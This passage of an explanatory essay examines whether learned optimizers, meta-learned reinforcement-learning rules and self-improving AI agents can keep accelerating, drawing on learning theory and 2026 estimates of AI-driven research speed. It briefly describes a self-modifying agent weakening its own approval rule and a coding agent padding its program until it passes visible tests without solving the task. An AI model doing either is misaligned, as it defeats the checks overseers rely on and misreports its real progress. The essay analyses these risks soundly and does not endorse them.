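GREMLIN also did well on four artificial games it had not been trained on, closing 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. Gaspard then tried both rules on six tasks that people had designed: Acrobot, where an agent swings up a jointed pendulum; LunarLander, where it lands a spacecraft; and four Atari games. The table rescales his average scores so that the untrained rule is at 0% and DQN is at 100%.

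| Task | GREMLIN | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 65% | 96% |
| LunarLander | 62% | 75% |
| Breakout | 27% | 2% |
| Space Invaders | 19% | 47% |
| Qbert | 49% | 287% |
| Seaquest | 37% | 117% |

GREMLIN improved on the untrained rule in every task but closed only about 43% of the gap to DQN on average. Unlike its training games, the human-designed tasks can last much longer than 128 steps, have up to 18 actions, and give rewards only rarely. In Acrobot, the agent has to build up momentum for some time before its actions improve its reward, while the training games give a reward at every step.

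Disco103 did worse than DQN on four of the six tasks, and on Breakout it hardly improved on the untrained rule. DeepMind had trained Disco103 on Atari games, among other games, so the unfamiliar parts were the small agent, its different view of the game and its short training run. A learned rule can therefore fail in a familiar game if it has to train an unfamiliar agent.

These figures come from five agents per task, and their scores varied widely. In Space Invaders, three of GREMLIN's agents came close to DQN's average, while the other two did worse than the untrained rule. Gaspard also trained GREMLIN only once, so training it again with the same method could give better or worse results.

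### Agents that change their own methods

A language model can also serve as the learner. In an agent, the model uses tools, reads the results and decides what to do next to reach a goal. The instructions, tools and memory around the model form its harness. An agent can often edit its own harness, and systems such as the Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite their own code. The outer loop then proposes changes to the agent and keeps those that improve its results.

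A system that improves itself needs an evaluator to measure whether a result is better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on such systems, and nearly all of the papers use a fixed evaluator from outside the system. The survey ranks evaluators from proof checkers, the most reliable, down to a model's judgement of its own work. Systems with more reliable evaluators have improved more. For example, training a model on its own successful answers works for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but less well elsewhere.

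A task can also be unfamiliar because it provides different feedback. Suppose an agent has improved its method on programming problems, where running the code shows which attempts succeed, and then starts giving tax advice with the same instructions and the same way of revising its drafts. The agent can't run the advice to check whether it is correct, so it would have to choose between drafts by its own judgement or another model's. Its method for improving drafts might therefore not carry over, even if its method for producing them did.

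Chen and colleagues describe studies of models that revise their own answers. In one study of literary translation, with nine language models and seven language pairs, revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and did less to improve faithfulness to the original. Another study found that models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make it worse. Because these studies concern revising single answers, they are only indirect evidence about methods that a system learns across many tasks.

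Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed improvement loops will fail when tasks change. Their example is STaR, which trains a language model on its own chains of reasoning when they lead to a correct answer. STaR cannot change how it chooses problems or learns from them, because people decided both in advance. A procedure that relies on correct answers would not help a robot learn delicate movements. Liu and van der Schaar also expect a fixed loop to work less well as a system's ability to produce answers outgrows its ability to check them.

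Liu and van der Schaar propose that agents should choose what to learn, decide how to learn it and judge their own progress. Voyager, an agent that plays the building game Minecraft, does part of this by keeping track of its skills and picking its next goals. It did better than a version that followed a human expert's list of goals. This suggests that choosing its own goals helped within Minecraft, but the comparison didn't test whether the method would work in another domain. Voyager also cannot change the procedure it uses to learn skills. Liu and van der Schaar say that their hypothesis still needs systematic studies.

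A system can also get better at its tasks without getting better at learning. In their survey, Chen and colleagues mention research agents whose results improved from one campaign to the next although they accumulated no knowledge of method, a problem the researchers call "scientific amnesia". To distinguish better performance from better learning, an experiment has to give the improved system and the original the same new tasks and compare how quickly each improves. Almost three quarters of the papers in the survey appeared in 2026, and it can cover work inside the leading AI companies only as far as they publish it.

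### Distance from the training tasks

In most of these cases, the gain shrinks as the new tasks move away from the training tasks, but no single measure of distance explains how much. VeLO handled new kinds of network reasonably well but failed on familiar kinds that were much larger, while Celo2 still worked when the network was a million times as large. The result depends on whether the learned rule relies on the property that has changed. VeLO chose update sizes based on the size of the network and the length of the run, whereas Celo2 fixes the size of each update relative to a step size that the user chooses.

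People supplied part of the solution by hand. Moudgil and colleagues knew that the scale of updates causes trouble in large networks, so they removed it from what the outer loop had to learn. Huang and colleagues gave their optimizer a hand-designed teacher. In Baxter's terms, much of the knowledge that made transfer possible was in the hyper-bias. Without such help, an outer loop would need training tasks that vary enough in size to reveal the problem. Large tasks take a lot of compute, which is why VeLO's outer loop favoured quick ones.

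A wider set of training tasks usually helps, but what the tasks add matters more than how many there are. The random rescaling in Celo2 added no new data and no new kind of network, yet it reduced the loss more than any other single ingredient in the table. This agrees with Du and colleagues' condition for learning shared features. A thousand more image tasks at one scale would be like the extra liver and kidney diseases, which add nothing about the thyroid. VeLO had seen image transformers and ImageNet photographs during training, but Celo2, which had seen neither, trained an image transformer on ImageNet in about half as many steps as VeLO.

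The evidence from reinforcement learning points in the same direction but is harder to interpret. Disco103 was stronger than Disco57 and learned from more varied games, but it also had more games in total. GREMLIN and DeepMind's rules differ even more in the amount of training. Disco57 needed about 34 billion steps to reach its best form, roughly 150 times as many as GREMLIN had. Gaspard suggests a cleaner experiment in which one outer loop repeats a fixed set of games and another gets a constant supply of new ones, with the same total number of steps. *Celo* (2025), the predecessor of Celo2, also leaves the effect of the mix of training tasks on learned optimizers to later work.

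## Does a limit on the gain limit the acceleration of nested improvement loops?

Baxter's ceiling on the gain limits how far the number of examples needed per task can fall. The debate about AI systems that build AI systems is mostly about how quickly one improvement follows another, so a loop can speed up for several rounds even if a fixed ceiling eventually stops it.

### How nesting changes the approach to the ceiling

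Suppose each task costs 1.0, of which 0.9 goes on things that all tasks share and 0.1 on things specific to that task. Once a loop has cut the shared cost by a factor *F*, the speed-up is

$$S=\frac{1}{0.1+0.9/F}$$

A simple outer loop halves the shared cost every round, so *F* is 2, 4, 8 and so on. In a nested arrangement, a second loop improves the first by doubling its reduction factor each round. The shared cost then falls by a factor of 2 in round one, 4 in round two and 8 in round three, so *F* is 2, 8 and 64 after those rounds.

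| Round | Speed-up with one loop | Speed-up with two loops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Limit | 10 | 10 |

Two loops get as far in four rounds as one loop does in ten. A third loop would approach the maximum speed-up in even fewer rounds, but that maximum would still be 10, because improving the shared part does not reduce the other 0.1.

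The ceiling is hard to infer from the early rounds. With two loops, the speed-up grows by a factor of 1.8 in the first round and 2.6 in the second, so someone who measured only those rounds would see progress accelerating. By the fourth round, the growth is only 13%. If 99% of the cost were shared, the ceiling would rise from 10 to 100, but the first-round speed-up would rise only from 1.82 to 1.98.

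The rounds may also become shorter if improving the method is a task of the same kind. If the first round takes ten weeks and each later one takes ten weeks divided by the speed-up so far, four rounds with two loops take about 19 weeks instead of 40. However, no round takes less than a week.

*System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaRSI-v1, a system with three nested levels. The lowest level changes a model's training data, weights or harness. The middle level decides the order of these changes and rewrites the way the system proposes them, and the top level revises the scheduling rule. The upper two levels may help the system find good changes sooner, but they do not alter how much the tasks have in common.

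A limit on the gain can also be high enough to allow very large effects. A research group that became ten times as fast would do a decade's work in a year.

### Tasks that change

Baxter's limit on the gain assumes a fixed environment and a fixed family of hypothesis spaces, and it is measured in examples, not time. Real improvement loops often differ on all three points.

An AI company's engineering problems change along with its chips, products and models, so some of what a loop has learned goes out of date. In the example, suppose that a tenth of the original shared cost, 0.09, comes back after every round. A single loop then settles at a shared cost of 0.18 and a speed-up of about 3.6, while two loops settle at 0.09 and about 5.3. Both speed-ups are below the ceiling of 10. Nesting therefore raises the speed-up that the system can sustain in a changing environment, because a faster learner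 adapts to the changes more quickly.

Researchers can also change the environment on purpose with a task generator, a program that makes up new tasks for the learner. A task generator produced the random games used to train GREMLIN. In some forms of self-play that Chen and colleagues survey, a language model invents problems and tries to solve them, starting with only the original model and no other training data.

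A generator can supply tasks that people forgot to collect, like the missing thyroid diseases. It can also change how much the tasks have in common. Suppose that, of the effort needed to learn a new written character, 0.6 goes to features common to all scripts, 0.3 to the conventions of its own script and 0.1 to the character itself. If every task comes from the same script, only the last 0.1 must be learned anew, so the gain is at most 1/0.1 = 10. If every task comes from a different script, only the 0.6 is shared, and the gain is at most 1/0.4 = 2.5. A wider environment may thus lower the limit on the gain while extending the gain to many more tasks.

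The designer still has to choose the generator, and this choice is a hyper-bias. Training on generated games, for example, only partly prepared GREMLIN for games designed by people. A generator for medical or legal problems would also need some way to tell good answers from bad ones.

### Methods that the designers never listed

A system that rewrites its own code can acquire methods outside its original family. This can raise a ceiling, as with the 500 task-specific weights that all follow from ten numbers. Does the loop then have any limit?

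Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, show that unlimited growth of this kind destroys a standard guarantee that holds for every possible source of data. The guarantee depends on the set of all answers that a system could ever come to give through changes its own decision rule would approve. It survives if and only if this set is small in the sense of having a finite VC dimension. The proof treats the set as one large hypothesis space and applies the textbook results for a fixed space.

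Their example is a learner that classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree *d* can label any *d* + 1 points in every possible way. If the learner raises the degree whenever this improves the fit, it can eventually fit any finite set of points perfectly, whatever their labels, so a perfect fit is no evidence about new points. A better method for adjusting the polynomial does not solve this problem. A coding agent can have the same problem if it adds tools, templates and planning steps until its program passes the visible tests. Each change looks justified, but together they may let the agent pass almost any small set of tests without solving the underlying task.

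Limiting the size of each new hypothesis space is not sufficient either. In the nine-cell grid, each division of the images into 64 groups gives a space with a VC dimension of 64, but together these spaces contain every labeling, so their union has a VC dimension of 512. A system that moves freely among them to fit one task is therefore unrestricted. Baxter's outer loop avoids this because it uses many tasks to choose the division. Wang and colleagues study a single fixed source of data, so the system must use the same data to justify every change.

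They propose a rule with two conditions for accepting a change. The new answer must reduce the error on separate validation data by more than a set margin, and it must belong to a family that someone fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most *K*. If *n* is the number of validation examples and δ the acceptable risk of a misleading result, the margin is 2ε + τ, where τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting and, leaving out constants,

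$$\varepsilon\approx\sqrt{\frac{K+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

With *K* = 100, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 validation examples, ε is about 10 percentage points, so a change must reduce the measured error by more than 20 points. With a million examples, a reduction of 2 points plus τ is enough.

Every accepted change then probably reduces the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 30%, the best answer in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is 1 point, the system can accept at most 20 changes. To get below 10%, it needs a larger family, which requires more data for the same accuracy. The rule must also be protected from the system. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent free to edit its own approval rule may weaken it, and that any safeguard for the rule would need protection too. They do not claim to have solved this problem.

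The theorem assumes that all examples come independently from one unchanging distribution, and that the system changes one aspect of itself at a time. It concerns the number of examples, not computing time. Like the textbook no-free-lunch theorem, it is a worst-case result, so a system that loses the guarantee may still learn well in practice. Learning theory has a weaker guarantee for families that grow in steps. A learner that requires more evidence for answers from larger families can still find the right one, but the number of examples it needs depends on the size of the family containing that answer. If the world is as regular as the compression results suggest, a self-modifying system could keep improving for a long time without the stronger guarantee.

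### Experiments that take less time

Baxter's model counts examples, so faster experiments don't change his limit on the gain, but they can still save a lot of time. Suppose a research problem takes 100 one-day experiments, ten of which are specific to it. Learning everything the problem shares with others reduces the work to ten days. If a better program then runs each experiment in an hour, the remaining ten experiments take ten hours, which is 240 times as fast as at the start.

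This route is available to AI research because many of its experiments are computer programs, but mostly unavailable where researchers have to wait for a harvest or for patients to recover.

Reductions in computing time can also be limited, however. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers a training process with two parts, of which AI can improve only one. If the parts originally take equal time, even unlimited progress on one can at most double the overall speed. Some components also have natural limits. For example, a low-level program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. In both cases progress may accelerate for a while and then slow down, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Other algorithms have improved by factors of hundreds or more and may have much further to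 go.

Faster research can also produce more ideas than the available computers can test. Some improvements also help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress in the main phase of training has been about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms are useless beyond a point set by the available computing power, so progress stops when that power stops growing. But researchers may have found methods suited to large runs simply because their companies kept building larger computers, so the historical pattern doesn't show what they would have found with a fixed amount of computing power.

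AI progress may increase the supply of computing power. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these lead to better models. This loop can speed up progress even if algorithms have reached a ceiling, though Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower than the research loop.

### Learning without outside information

A system might seem able to avoid all these costs by training on its own output. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, explain why imitation alone gives no improvement. If *Q* is the distribution of texts that the current model produces and *R* is its successor's distribution, the successor's average training loss is

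$$H(Q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R)$$

The first term does not depend on the successor. The second measures the difference between the two distributions and is zero only if they are identical, so the best possible successor is an exact copy.

The copy gets worse when the number of samples is finite. Zenil and colleagues calculate this for a simple model that replaces its probabilities with the frequencies in *N* of its own samples. The chance that two random outputs differ, a measure of diversity, falls on average by a fraction 1/*N* in each generation. With 1,000 samples, half the diversity is gone after about 690 generations. Neural networks are more complicated, and people who train them usually keep older data as well, which can prevent this loss of diversity.

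A shrinking share of outside data can be enough to eliminate a model's error. Suppose each generation mixes the current model's distribution with the true one. If the true distribution's share is a half, then a third, then a quarter and so on, only a hundredth of the initial error remains after 99 generations. If the shares are a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, the error never falls below half its initial value. Zenil and colleagues use this result to correct the stronger claim that the share must stay above some fixed level.

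They also use the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot add information about the outside world. More computing can still make existing information usable. For example, suppose a list of 1,024 digits contains a single 1 at an unknown position. The list fixes the position, which is 10 bits of information. A learner with time to read only half of the list gets 5.5 bits on average, and a faster one could get all 10 from the same data. A system can therefore improve for some time by doing more computation on the data it already has.

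This argument limits real improvement loops much less than the paper's subtitle suggests. According to the subtitle, self-improvement and the Singularity are "not near without symbolic model synthesis". Zenil and colleagues count the rules of chess, the results of running a program and a proof checker's verdict as outside signals, even if the system generates all its own games, programs and proofs. A company also has such a signal when it tests whether a new training program works better. Zenil and colleagues use "symbolic model synthesis" to mean building and testing explicit programs, equations or other models, which a neural network could also do.

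The argument matters more where a system must also improve its own tests. The rules of chess are fixed, but a system investigating an unfamiliar physical process has to decide what to measure and which experiments would distinguish between explanations. If the same model proposes the changes, sets the tests and judges the results, the score may rise only because the model's proposals match its own judgments more often.

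### Whether skill at AI research is enough

One reply to all these limits is that a loop needs to be good only at AI research. It could fail at law or medicine and still build better AI systems faster and faster. AI research may also suit such a loop, since its problems have much in common and a computer can check many of the results. Cunningham and colleagues express this by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. Their condition for accelerating progress in algorithms does not include broad capabilities.

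Accelerating progress in algorithms does not guarantee accelerating progress elsewhere. The condition for broad capabilities to accelerate has an additional term, which measures how the benefit of better algorithms changes as the algorithms improve. Suppose the feedback within AI research has a strength of 1.2, where anything above 1 means acceleration, and each 1% improvement in algorithms makes broad capabilities 0.5% less responsive to further improvements, perhaps because useful data about medicine or management are scarce. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, so AI research accelerates while progress in other fields slows down.

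Published improvement loops are concentrated in fields where work is easy to check. Tan and colleagues counted 55 loops in 22 fields and ranked the fields by how one can check whether work is good, from running a test to relying on expert judgement. Of the 55 loops, 53 are in fields where work can be checked by a test, a simulation or reproducing a known result. The exceptions are a loop in robotic manipulation and a narrow one in law that classifies charges. The count more than doubled in August 2026, but none of the 33 new loops was in a field where checking takes more than a simulation.

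Differences in what models know about each field don't fully explain this. In economics, clinical decisions, law, history and philosophy, models scored between 68% and 81% on knowledge tests, about as well as in many fields where loops exist. Across the 17 fields with comparable scores, Tan and colleagues found that ease of checking still predicted the number of loops after controlling for the models' knowledge, while knowledge was only a weak predictor after controlling for ease of checking.

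The count shows where researchers have built loops, but it does not prove that loops cannot work elsewhere. Researchers may have chosen easy fields because they could get convincing results there with less effort. Tan and colleagues argue that self-improvement must move into open scientific and engineering work, but they too tested MetaRSI-v1 only on programming and on science questions with fixed answers.

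Some parts of AI research are also hard to check. Seeing whether a faster program gives the same output takes little time, but finding out whether a new type of network is worth developing takes far more. Chen and colleagues add that someone has to decide which questions deserve an experiment, and that better checking does not settle this. Models may be getting better at these decisions too. According to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025.

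A narrow loop could still bring broad progress if it found a method that learns new subjects from very few examples. Cunningham and colleagues regard this as possible. Such a method would reduce the number of trials a new subject needs, but not how long each one takes. If a school reform takes two years to show results and a learner needs ten trials, each building on the last, the learner will take 20 years. A better learner that needed only two trials would still take four. Running trials at once would help only to the extent that later trials do not depend on earlier results.

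### Evidence on the pace of AI research

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how strong the feedback was by 2026. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up even when the number of researchers, the amount of computing power and other outside inputs stay the same. The strength of the feedback is the product of three numbers, and self-sustaining acceleration requires a product above 1.

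The first number is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both roughly tripled each year, so it is about 1. The second is the proportional increase in research effort that comes from a one-point increase in capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The third is the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency increases by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), which they estimate at 6.5. For the product to exceed 1, each index point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

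The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude's score rose by 16 points between February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any productivity gain, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives a feedback strength of about 0.56. If the strength stayed at that level, feedback would make long-run progress about 1/(1 − 0.56) = 2.3 times as fast as without it. But progress would gradually slow if the outside inputs stopped growing.

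All three numbers are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, also notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The calculation may also understate the growth of research effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort were growing ninefold a year while algorithms still improved threefold, the first number would be 0.5, and each index point would have to raise productivity by about 31%. However, Cunningham and colleagues believe that the return to each point has been rising, so a past average can underestimate the present value.

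In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the estimate a loose first draft. Two of the paper's co-authors write in the note that they find none of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate is also weak evidence for or against a ceiling, because it averages over shared and task-specific work, and in the two-loop example the feedback looks strong until most of the shared work is gone.

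Rapid progress is not evidence of strong feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further research becomes harder. The result is a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic, and improvements build on each other if it is above 1. An AI system can pass this point before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid below it, for instance because companies keep adding computing power.

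Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI progress will look more linear than exponential, because adding agents to a problem produces more and more repeated and wasted work. According to The Decoder, however, Anthropic thinks the trend is unlikely to stall because it has seen no flattening so far. The two-loop example also shows no flattening in its first two rounds.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help, and says that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's research AI performs, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude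 led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but was not fully autonomous in any area.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If AI had made the 26% instantaneous and left everything else unchanged, the work overall would go only 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because supervision takes time. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI's work is a risk.

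Some of the work has become much faster, but not all of it. Anthropic reported that the lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of that code has become the bottleneck, which the company describes as an example of Amdahl's law.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap in 2026. AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. If the 180% applied throughout and the rest of the work took as long as before, coding would have taken about 36% of the time per release before the tools, and even instant coding would raise releases by about 56%. A smaller increase in activity would imply that coding took a larger share of the time.

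These bottlenecks may not be task-specific in Baxter's sense. Reviewing code or deciding what to release may follow patterns that a system can learn from earlier projects, in which case the current limit on speed will rise. The figures show which steps are slow today, but they don't show which steps must start from scratch on every project.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing power, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone added almost nothing while doubling both added a great deal, computing power would be the limiting input. Better AI researchers could not then speed up the work much until they had more computing power or needed fewer experiments.
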